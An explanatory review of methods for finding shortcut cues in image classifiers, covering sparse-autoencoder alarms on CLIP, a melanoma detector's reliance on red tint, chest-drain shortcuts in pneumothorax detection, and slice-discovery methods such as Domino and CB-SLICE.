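The second alarm compares a latent's relevance in one image with its usual relevance for the class. Let μ_j and σ_j be the mean and standard deviation of its relevance over training images of the class. The alarm goes off when

$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Suppose the relevance of a "building site" latent to the word "crane" averages 0.001 on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If its relevance is 0.021 in a photograph of a building site, z is 10.

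The threshold of three comes from the normal distribution, in which only about one value in 740 is that far above the mean. Relevance is unlikely to follow this distribution, because most latents are inactive in most images. Suppose a latent has a relevance of 0.01 in 2 of 200 class images and zero in the rest. The mean is then 0.0001 and the standard deviation about 0.001, so even those two ordinary members of the class would have a z of about 10. To reduce such false alarms, Dreyer and colleagues also required at least ten non-zero activations, and then they inspected the flagged latents by hand. They report the cases they kept but not how many they rejected, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. (In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model does this kind of screening for chest X-rays.)

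Inspection by hand works only if people can recognise what a latent responds to. The *clarity* of a latent is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the images that activate it most, taken over all pairs:

$$\text{clarity}_j=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_k)$$

The clarity measure comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. In its user studies, the interpretability measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. When Dreyer and colleagues applied clarity to 17,455 latents of one CLIP model, most scored low. Latents with strong peak activations were usually clearer (a correlation of 0.75) and are also more likely to have high relevance. A faint cue, such as a slight blur, could still affect predictions through a latent that nobody can interpret.

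### 232 ways to mislead CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues ran the second alarm on a fifth of ImageNet's training images. For each class name, they took images from other classes that CLIP found about as similar to the name as real members of the class, and looked for latents with unusually high relevance. They ended up with 232 failure cases of four kinds:

- **Words with two meanings (76 cases):** The prompt "crane" matches both the bird and the machine.
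- **Compound nouns (78 cases):** For a name such as "Egyptian cat", an image may get a high score by matching only part of the name.
- **Text in the image (21 cases):** Writing in the picture raises the similarity to the class name.
- **Spurious cues (57 cases):** The image shows something that often accompanies the class, but not the class itself.

They then tested whether better prompts would help. They tried using a longer class name and putting the name into sentences such as "an image of a crane". The table shows how much each change raised the AUC for telling real members of the class from the misleading images. The test also included 50 known ImageNet cues from Neuhaus and colleagues.

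| Failure | Longer name | Sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | +0.135 | +0.020 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | +0.068 | +0.063 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cues | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

Better prompt wording clearly helps with ambiguous words but makes no measurable difference for spurious cues. This makes sense because spurious cues are part of the image, not the prompt.

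Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings did much better than text prompts on ambiguous names and text in images, but worse on spurious cues. Such a classifier learns from labelled images instead of a class name, so it can pick up any cue in the embedding that correlates with the label. Dreyer and colleagues selected the 232 cases because they misled a text prompt, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to text prompts. Even so, text prompts did better on spurious cues. Dreyer and colleagues also found the cases with one of the smaller CLIP models, which may exaggerate how much more robust the larger ones are.

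### The melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues built a melanoma detector by training a linear classifier on top of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for images of skin lesions. They trained it to separate 3,629 images of melanoma from 4,000 images of other lesions, all from ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin photographs.

They also trained a new SAE on ISIC images and ranked its latents by their average relevance to the answer "non-melanoma". Two of the most relevant latents responded to a red or pink tint in the background and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output.

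ISIC combines images from several hospitals, and the link between redness and malignancy differs among them. Red images from a hospital in Vienna tend to show benign lesions, while those from a hospital in Barcelona tend to show malignant ones. Orange stickers are another potential shortcut in the collection. Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) reports that lesions marked with them were mostly benign, possibly because doctors often used the stickers on children.

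To test whether the classifier relied on redness, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum.

| Accuracy on | Original images | More red |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

Adding red made the classifier more likely to label both kinds of lesion "non-melanoma". It missed about 20 of every 100 melanomas in the original images and about 40 in the reddened ones. Overall accuracy could hide this failure, because if one lesion in ten were a melanoma, accuracy would rise from 69% to 81% while the number of missed melanomas doubled.

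Dreyer and colleagues then trained a second classifier to rely less on redness. They took non-melanoma images only, and subtracted the average embedding of those with a low activation of the main red latent from the average of those with a high activation. This gives a direction u for redness that should not pick up the diagnosis itself. During training, they shifted each embedding x by a random amount along this direction:

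$$x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u$$

Here p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the shifts (0.5 in the main experiment). If the classifier gives weight to u, these shifts change its score at random, which increases its training error. Training therefore reduces that weight. Adding red lowered this classifier's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6 (with standard errors of about 2 points). Larger values of α reduced the effect further.

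*EXPOSE* (2026) uses a related approach for tissue images, masking hospital-specific latents while training a linear classifier to predict relapse.

### Why the edited images are stronger evidence

To conclude from attribution alone that the classifier relies on red skin, one has to assume that the latent represents red skin and that no other latents carry the same information. Editing the image requires neither assumption because it changes the colour itself, and the change can reach the classifier through any latent or through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

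The size of the effect would have been hard to predict from attribution, which might have made the cue seem minor. The two red latents accounted for an average of 4.9% and 2.8% of the output, yet the edit doubled the number of missed melanomas. These figures aren't directly comparable, because relevance measures a latent's contribution in ordinary images, while the edit made the images much redder than usual.

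*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* gives a clearer example of how attribution can mislead. The researchers examined a melanoma classifier based on VGG16 and found individual neurons that responded to red skin, plasters and rulers. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer slightly improved accuracy on images without these cues. But when the researchers laid a transparent red tint over test images, accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by more than 20%. If they had checked only ordinary accuracy, they could have concluded that removing the neurons had fixed the problem. Retraining on images with artificially added cues made the classifier much less sensitive to them.

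Adding red made that classifier worse on non-melanoma images. Even the direction of this effect was unexpected, because red skin was strongly relevant to its answer "non-melanoma", and adding red had helped the CLIP-based classifier on such images. The tint also faded the pictures, which may partly explain the result.

The edit in the CLIP experiment has a similar weakness, because it changed the lesion as well as the background. Many melanomas are dark, and doubling the red value makes a dark lesion lighter. The classifier may have missed some melanomas because they looked paler, even if it ignored the surrounding skin. Doubling the green or blue value instead would have been a useful control. Training the second classifier to ignore the red direction removed about three quarters of the drop, which is some reassurance. However, that direction comes from embeddings of whole images, so it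 may also include the colour of the lesion.

This matters because redness can be a real sign of melanoma, since some melanomas have little pigment and look pink or red. In the second classifier, the main red latent counted as evidence *for* melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the latent responds to the lesion itself. Reddening only the surrounding skin, and then only the lesion, would show which area's redness the classifier relies on.

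## Chest drains in pneumothorax detection: a language model screens the latents

Dreyer and colleagues looked through suspicious latents by hand, but a more recent experiment on chest X-rays used a language model to do this. The classifier is meant to detect *pneumothorax*, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows clearly on later X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

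### The patients without a drain

Chest drains treat pneumothorax, so a classifier that relies on them does worst on untreated patients. These patients most need detection, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually harmless. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem *hidden stratification* because the errors fall in a subgroup that nobody labelled.

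They examined a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and 80% did. The network's AUC for separating pneumothorax cases from images without pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

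When the network predicted a pneumothorax, it was correct for 90% of images with a chest drain and 60% of images without one. Some of this difference would remain even if the network did not use drains to make its predictions, because pneumothorax is more common among patients with a drain.

The 80% may be too high. If all three AUCs use the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is a weighted average of the other two, and a value of 0.87 implies that about 59% of the cases had drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of manual labels, which show drains in 1,692 of 2,665 test cases (63%).

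The diagnoses are uncertain too, because software extracted them from written reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment still have a positive label. In these images, the drain may be the clearest remaining sign of the disease.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the test in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) with classifiers trained on CheXpert, another large collection. Two data science students without medical training labelled the drains. The table compares AUCs for pneumothorax cases with and without a drain.

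| Source | Test images | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The size of the gap depends on the comparison images as well as the classifier. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used only images without drains as negative cases, so a classifier could separate these from the positive cases with drains just by detecting drains. Pedersen and colleagues also split the negative cases by drain status, so drains can't help rank the images within each group. This may partly explain the small gap.

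Oakden-Rayner and colleagues revealed this subgroup without a dictionary by clustering the network's features for the pneumothorax cases. Only 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same method did not work on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

*Slicing Through Bias* used a similar approach and found a new cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Among patients with atelectasis, ECG cables, the wires that record the heartbeat, appeared in 99% of the sampled images from the best cluster but 50% of those from the worst. Among patients without it, the pattern reversed, with cables in 10% of the best cluster and 95% of the worst. One would expect this if the classifier treats cables as a sign of disease.

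### Screening 120 latents

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI interpretability company Goodfire looked for such cues with a sparse autoencoder. Their experiment makes the drain shortcut as strong as possible. Of the 1,152 training images from CheXpert, 576 show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 show neither. With no bias-conflicting images, a classifier that detects only drains fits the training labels perfectly.

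The encoder is RAD-DINO, which learned from about 840,000 chest X-rays without any text. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that the encoder does well on tasks involving tubes and lines, so it probably represents drains clearly. Fel and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged, average its output over all patches, and train a linear classifier on the resulting 768 numbers.

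They also trained a top-k SAE on RAD-DINO's output, with 12,288 latents and k = 64. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each training image, which suits a thin tube better than the mean because the tube covers few patches. They then computed how well these values separated images with pneumothorax from those without, measured by AUC. They kept the 120 latents with AUCs furthest from 0.5 in either direction, since a latent active mainly in images without pneumothorax also separates the classes.

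This ranking can't distinguish drain latents from disease latents, because drains and disease always occur together in the training images. Fel and colleagues therefore asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge each latent. It saw the five training X-rays in which the latent was most active, with the active patches highlighted. It did not see any drain labels or which class the latent was associated with. They tried two prompts:

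- **The tube prompt** explains that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain, and asks how specifically the latent marks a tube or line, from 0 to 10. They kept 24 latents that the model classed as drains or tubes and scored at least 8.
- **The general prompt** asks whether the latent marks something that is not evidence of pneumothorax but could correlate with the label. It does not mention drains. They kept 38 latents with a score of at least 8, including 18 of the 24 from the tube prompt.

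The model gave one latent a score of 10 with the tube prompt and 9 with the general prompt, and both times described it as a drain crossing the chest at an angle. With the general prompt, it also gave scores of 9 to latents for ECG leads near the shoulders, printed text and side markers along the top border, and the edge of a black strip at the bottom. The text includes "portable" and "upright". Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who can't leave their beds, which may be why this text correlates with drains.

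The general prompt lists medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples of misleading cues, so the model mostly found things it had been told to look for. Using the prompt still saved people from inspecting 120 latents, but finding a cue that nobody had thought to list would be a harder test.

### From latents to a penalty

The next step turns the selected latents into directions that the classifier should ignore. Fel and colleagues use 600 further X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. For each image, they standardise each selected latent's highest activation so that all latents count equally, then average these values into one score. Among the 300 images with pneumothorax, they give the 120 with the highest scores the pseudo-label "cue present" and the 120 with the lowest scores "cue absent", and leave out the 60 in between. They do the same for the 300 images without pneumothorax.

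Subtracting the average embedding of the "absent" images from that of the "present" images gives a direction v. Both groups contain equal numbers of pneumothorax cases, which helps keep the disease out of v. Pairing the images and finding the directions along which the differences within pairs vary most gives more directions. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains can be on either side of the chest and follow different paths.

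As a check, they computed a drain direction from the drain labels. With either prompt, the eight directions from the latents captured 98% of its length. Eight random directions in 768-dimensional space would capture about 10%. Directions taken from real X-rays would capture more than that, because X-ray embeddings vary much more in some directions than others, but 98% is still good evidence that the selected latents represent drains.

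They then train the linear classifier with an added penalty on attribution. For a single direction v of length 1, one version of the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((w\cdot v)(v\cdot z)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here L_class is the usual classification loss, z is an image's embedding, w contains the classifier's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The toy waterbird classifier from the first section has w = (1, −0.5), and the "water" direction is v = (0.8, −0.6). For the gull patch, z = (3.4, 1.2), so w·v is 1.1 and v·z is 2.0. Their product, 2.2, is the attribution of "water" in that example, and its square adds 4.84λ to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by turning w until w·v is close to zero, so that the water barely affects the score even though the embedding still contains it.

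### One patient is worth four points

The classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when trained on balanced data. The best runs using directions from the selected latents matched or exceeded the balanced-data result, and the two prompts did about equally well.

The test set has 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, so each patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is 14 correct answers out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%. For 33.3%, the interval is about 18% to 53%. Fel and colleagues average their results over three training runs, which reduces the randomness from training but not the uncertainty from having only 25 patients per group.

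The difference between ordinary and balanced training is five or six patients. It is probably real, since several other experiments have found the same shortcut. But a run that beats balanced training by 4 points has classified only one more patient correctly. The results therefore support the claim that the penalty repairs much of the damage, but don't show that it works better than balanced data.

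Taking the worst of four small groups also lowers the score. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65% on every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 55% on average, because it would usually score low on one of the groups by chance. Balanced training is a weak reference in any case, since random guessing would be right for half of the patients in each group.

The test groups differ in pneumothorax and drains, not in ECG leads, printed text or borders, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier relied on those other cues. Fel and colleagues also don't compare their selection with 24 or 38 latents picked at random from the 120, a comparison that would show how much the language model's judgement contributed.

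Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested a simpler correction for the same shortcut. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases and 25% of the other cases had drains. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, but 0.226 on images that showed only one of the two. In the second group, the network usually scored a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax higher than a patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

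They then adjusted the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Afterwards, both AUCs were 0.73. The network had therefore learned to recognise the disease to some extent, but the drain had outweighed that information in the final score. This supports correcting only the final classifier, as Fel and colleagues do. But adjusting the scores requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, which a classifier trained with the penalty doesn't need.

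### Where the drain labels come in

Fel and colleagues write that they use no drain annotations to build the directions from the latents. This is true of the screening and the pseudo-labels, but the full pipeline still depends on drain labels in two ways.

First, they chose the number of directions and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires drain labels for all 100 validation patients. Each validation group has only 25 patients, so this choice is noisy.

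Second, the 600 images that receive pseudo-labels contain exactly 150 of each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Selecting them required drain labels, and half of the images are the bias-conflicting ones that the training set lacks. In an ordinary sample, the pseudo-labels would be less accurate. *Slicing Through Bias* reports drains in about half of the CheXpert patients with pneumothorax, but in only 23% of the men and 15% of the women without it. At those rates, about 45 to 70 of 300 patients without pneumothorax would have a drain. The method would still label 120 of them "cue present", so at least two in five of these labels would be wrong. A stricter cut-off would help, but choosing one requires a rough idea of how common the cue is.

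The drain labels are also imperfect, because they come from an automatic detector. Kina and Petersen trained a detector on the two students' labels and measured an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. To limit errors, they kept only the images the detector was most confident about. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH-CXR14 images that a similar detector had labelled "no drain", and three showed a drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but with 25 patients per group, even two or three wrong labels could noticeably shift the worst-group accuracy.

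### Can a language model judge the latents?

Language models read chest X-rays unreliably. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared several of them with experienced intensive care doctors. On findings related to pneumothorax, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.500, or chance level, although there were few positive cases. The models scored 0.52 to 0.54 on judging where a catheter entered the body, while the doctors scored about 0.95.

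Screening latents is easier than making a diagnosis, because the language model is given five examples at once with the relevant area highlighted. But it still has to tell a tube from real evidence such as the edge of the collapsed lung, which appears as a thin line. If it mistakes this line for a tube, the penalty will train the classifier to ignore a sign of the disease. A radiologist could rate the same 120 latents to measure how often the model makes this mistake.

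The list of latents might be short enough for a radiologist to screen in full. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten latents could recover up to 87.8% of the performance of the original medical image embeddings.

A language model can also look for cues in text. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) start with the pneumothorax cases that a classifier gets right and those it misses. They map the classifier's features into the embedding space of a version of CLIP for chest X-rays, and subtract the average of the missed cases from the average of the correct ones. They then retrieve the 100 sentences from radiology reports that best match this difference, several of which mention chest tubes. GPT-4o reads the sentences, proposes cues and writes new sentences to test each one. Images that poorly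 match a cue's test sentences form a suspected error slice.

The classifier was about 98% accurate on pneumothorax cases that seemed to have a chest tube and 31% accurate on those that didn't. Ghosh and colleagues report a higher accuracy of 60.3% for all pneumothorax patients without tubes. The slice with 31% accuracy may look worse because LADDER selects it using the classifier's own features, which could also favour images that are hard for other reasons. Retraining the classifier's last layer raised accuracy for the whole group without tubes to 76.2%.

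Unlike the SAE method, LADDER starts from the classifier's errors. It also depends on what radiologists write in their reports. They mention chest tubes but have no reason to mention a black strip at the bottom of an image, which a dictionary can still represent.

### Domino on hidden medical subgroups

Domino is another way to look for hidden subgroups without drain labels. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version that clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and the classifier's predictions, without using their true labels. This version can therefore group new patients' images before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses, although measuring the classifier's accuracy in each cluster still requires them.

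In the first test, Bissoto and colleagues added two artefacts to CheXpert images, a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and a set of bright vertical lines, and trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart. At the strongest setting, each artefact appeared in 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. The researchers treated the lines as a known attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing accuracy with and without the lines did not reveal the much larger gaps that the tag caused. Domino's clusters did reveal them, and accuracy on the purest clusters was close to that on the true subgroups.

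The second test used real images without planted artefacts. On CheXpert, Domino consistently found clusters with less than 60% accuracy, while most clusters were at around 90%. No group of patients defined by recorded attributes such as sex and age had accuracy this low. The clusters didn't correspond to those attributes either, so it remains unclear what the patients in the worst clusters have in common. On a collection of skin lesions, the clusters matched lesion colour and size fairly well. One cluster, with 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, had an accuracy of 5%.

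That 5% accuracy implies that the classifier labelled at least 684 of the 721 benign lesions as malignant. The figure is less informative than it seems because the clustering uses the classifier's predictions and can group images labelled "malignant". Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so most such predictions could be false alarms, and the cluster would have a low accuracy even if its images had little else in common. Sex and age groups don't depend on the predictions, so comparing them with Domino's clusters is uneven. Domino also had 15 clusters, and the gap between the best and worst of 15 groups tends to be larger by chance than the gap between two.

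*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* appeared at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer asked how many images each cluster contained, and another noted that the paper had no significance tests. Bissoto and colleagues agreed to add the cluster sizes but left the tests for later work.

They also found that BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, gave similar results to ordinary CLIP, though both encoders could miss the same subtle cues. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering embeddings is poorly suited to finding failures caused by how an X-ray was taken, because training encourages deep networks to ignore such variation. The SAE method shares this limitation.

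## CB-SLICE: error slices built from labelled concepts

CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in May 2026, uses concepts that are fixed before training, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns latents that people name afterwards. Every image has a label for each concept, and the classifier predicts the class from those concepts alone. When it makes a mistake, it has either predicted a concept incorrectly or predicted the wrong class from the concepts.

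The classifier is a concept bottleneck model with two parts. A *concept encoder* estimates the probability of each concept from the image, and a *label predictor* predicts the class from the concepts. For Waterbirds, the concepts are 112 bird attributes, such as size and bill colour, and four backgrounds (bamboo forest, forest, lake and ocean). Konforti and colleagues round each probability to "yes" or "no" before passing it to the label predictor, because the exact values can carry other information about the image. A user can overwrite a concept by hand and see how the predicted class changes, much like ablating a latent.

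### From wrong predictions to slices

CB-SLICE uses only the validation images that the classifier gets wrong. For each image and each concept i, it measures how much the prediction would change if the concept had a different value:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)$$

Here ĉᵢ is the encoder's probability for the concept, and ŷ is the predicted class probabilities. The other two ŷ terms are the class probabilities after setting the concept to "no" (0) or "yes" (1). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

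Suppose the classifier is given an image of a landbird in front of a lake and predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9. The encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8, which rounds to "yes". Setting the concept to "yes" changes nothing, so the second term is zero. Setting it to "no" lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.4, a divergence of 0.75, and the score is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If the encoder had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the same change in the prediction would have scored 0.0075. With rounded concepts, the score therefore gives more weight to concepts that the encoder predicts with less certainty. A lake detected with near certainty could score low even if the label predictor relies on it heavily.

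CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then clusters the misclassified images by the encoder's confidence in each of those concepts, using a mixture model similar to Domino's. Two extra terms in the objective favor clusters whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, one cluster might contain small birds that the encoder predicted to be medium-sized.

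To explain a cluster, CB-SLICE changes each concept again, this time measuring how much the change affects whether the image belongs to the cluster. The concepts with the largest average effect become the cluster's keywords. Each keyword is listed with the encoder's answer and whether that answer was right. CB-SLICE also ranks the clusters so that people can start with the most useful ones. A cluster ranks higher if its images are similar and the classifier gives them the same wrong answer, and lower if it is very small.

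The keywords can distinguish two kinds of failure that need different fixes. Konforti and colleagues show this on MNIST-Sum, a dataset they made from pairs of handwritten digits between 0 and 3, each labelled with the sum of its digits. In one cluster, the encoder misidentified a 3 on the right as a 2, so the classifier predicted 5 instead of 6. More varied examples of the digit 3 might help. Another cluster contained pairs of 1s. In the training data, 90% of these pairs were red, and the classifier failed on uncoloured ones. The encoder had identified both digits correctly, but the label predictor was trained on too few uncoloured pairs of 1s to learn the right sum. More of these pairs in the training data would help, whereas better digit recognition wouldn't.

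### Comparison with other methods

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNIST-Sum and MetaShift. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, and its concept labels come from CLIP. Each cell of the table gives Precision@10, then *purity*, the share of all the images in a discovered slice that belong to the matching true slice.

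| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

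These figures are for a model that learns the concepts first, then the classes. When both parts train together, CB-SLICE scores 0.83 on Waterbirds and Domino scores 0.62. CB-SLICE has the highest purity everywhere, but its lead in Precision@10 varies. GEORGE matches it on MetaShift, and on Waterbirds the gap between CB-SLICE and Domino is no larger than the variation between training runs.

Much of the lead in purity comes from discarding the images that the classifier gets right. The reported accuracies imply that the classifier misclassified about 115 of the 3,696 Waterbirds validation images:

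| Group | Images | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,722 | about 3 |
| Landbird on water | 155 | 28 |
| Waterbird on land | 44 | 23 |
| Waterbird on water | 775 | 61 |

The two true slices make up 44% of the images that CB-SLICE clusters, but only 5% of the full set that Domino clusters. Sorting the errors by true class, without concepts, would give one list in which 28 of 31 images are landbirds on water and another in which 23 of 84 are waterbirds on land. The average purity of these two lists is 0.59, more than three times Domino's, and using the concepts raises it to 0.70.

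CB-SLICE also uses the validation images' true concept labels, which include the backgrounds. Grouping the images by their class and background labels would recover both slices perfectly, but it is difficult to know which of the 116 concepts to group by.

HiBug2 tries every combination of up to three concepts and keeps those on which accuracy is below average. Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels too, yet it scored only 0.20 on Waterbirds. Running it on both classes at once probably lowered the score, but they did so because searching each class separately produced slices too small to score. Of the validation images with water backgrounds, 155 show landbirds and 775 show waterbirds, so a slice defined only by water would be 17% landbirds. The score is therefore weak evidence of how HiBug2 performs when it searches one class at a time.

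### Bird size and background

CB-SLICE offers an explanation for why these classifiers misclassify a fifth of landbirds on water. In one slice of landbirds that the classifier labelled as waterbirds, the main wrong concept was "medium size". About 94% of the images with that concept label show waterbirds, although waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the dataset. Practically all medium-sized birds in front of a lake are waterbirds. If the encoder wrongly labels a landbird on a lake as medium-sized, the size and the lake both point the label predictor to "waterbird", and together they outweigh the other cues.

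A similar slice had "medium size", "no small size" and "no black bill" as wrong concepts. For the same images, Domino and the caption-based method Bias-to-Text produced words such as "beach" and "ocean". Those words are accurate, but they would also fit the 80% of landbirds on water that the classifier gets right.

This diagnosis is more specific than "water background", but it may be incomplete. Overwriting a concept shows how the label predictor uses it, but not why the encoder got it wrong. The encoder is an ordinary ResNet-18 that takes the whole image as input. Because medium-sized birds usually appear on water in the training images, it may have learned to predict size partly from the background. In that case, the lake would still cause the error, by leading the encoder to predict the wrong size. This is easy to test because Waterbirds images are composites. One could paste the same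 landbird onto a forest background and check whether the encoder still predicts that it is medium-sized.

### Why Domino's score varies between papers

Choi and Lim list Domino at 90% on Waterbirds, a figure they copied from Marani and colleagues, who ran Yenamandra and colleagues' benchmark. Zhang and colleagues, in the GH-ESD paper, list it at 100%, which they copied from Yenamandra and colleagues' original result. This difference is trivial, since Waterbirds has two true slices and the score depends on just 20 images. Konforti and colleagues report 53% to 72%, depending on the classifier. That drop is large enough to matter, and it comes from a different set-up.

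| | Yenamandra and colleagues | Konforti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds images | 5,794 | 3,696 |
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 (39%) | 155 (4.2%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 (11%) | 44 (1.2%) |
| Score of a random slice | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Classifier | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 or bottleneck model |
| CelebA label | Blond hair | Sex |
| CelebA error slices | 1 | 2 |
| Domino on Waterbirds | 1.0 | 0.53–0.72 |
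| Domino on CelebA | 0.9 | 0.61–0.64 |

The mix of images is probably the main cause on Waterbirds. Yenamandra and colleagues use the official test set, which is balanced across backgrounds. Konforti and colleagues merged the official validation and test sets and drew a sample with the same bias as the training set, arguing that a balanced set reveals information about the slices that nobody would have in practice.

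This effect can be large. Suppose a method flags 90% of the waterbirds on land and wrongly flags 5% of the waterbirds on water. In the balanced test set, it flags 578 images correctly and 32 wrongly, so 95% of the flagged images are right. In the skewed set, it flags 40 correctly and 39 wrongly, so only 51% are right. The method recognises land equally well in both sets, but the skewed set has far fewer waterbirds on land.

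The number of slices also matters, because more slices offer more chances of a good match. Konforti and colleagues chose the number for Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means using the silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate. This gave Domino 4 slices on Waterbirds, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues used 25. CB-SLICE divided far fewer images into 10 slices. Four slices of equal size would contain 924 images each, so even if one slice held all 44 waterbirds on land, they would make up less than 5% of it. Clear separation also has little to do with errors, since the best-separated clusters may simply be images of beaches and images of forests.

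The classifier also affects the result, because Domino groups images partly by their predictions. With the same images and the same number of slices, its score rose with the number of waterbirds on land that the classifier got wrong:

| Classifier | Waterbirds on land misclassified (of 44) | Domino's Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 11 | 0.53 |
| Bottleneck model, parts trained together | 16 | 0.62 |
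| Bottleneck model, parts trained in sequence | 23 | 0.72 |

Three classifiers are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense, because a method that looks for groups of errors has little data to work with if there are only 11 errors of a certain kind. When Konforti and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a DenseNet-121, Domino's scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.56, while CB-SLICE's stayed at about 0.8.

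On CelebA, both papers use standard splits, so the change of task is a more likely explanation. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in the validation set but 2% of the men, which makes them harder to find when the class is "man". The ordinary sex classifier also classified 95.6% of the 182 blond men correctly, making about eight errors, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour classifier misclassified more than half of the blond men. Konforti and colleagues describe the second slice in the sex task as women with heavy make-up, but their accuracy figures point to women without make-up. The sequentially trained model was 98% accurate on women with lipstick and 68% accurate on women without it.

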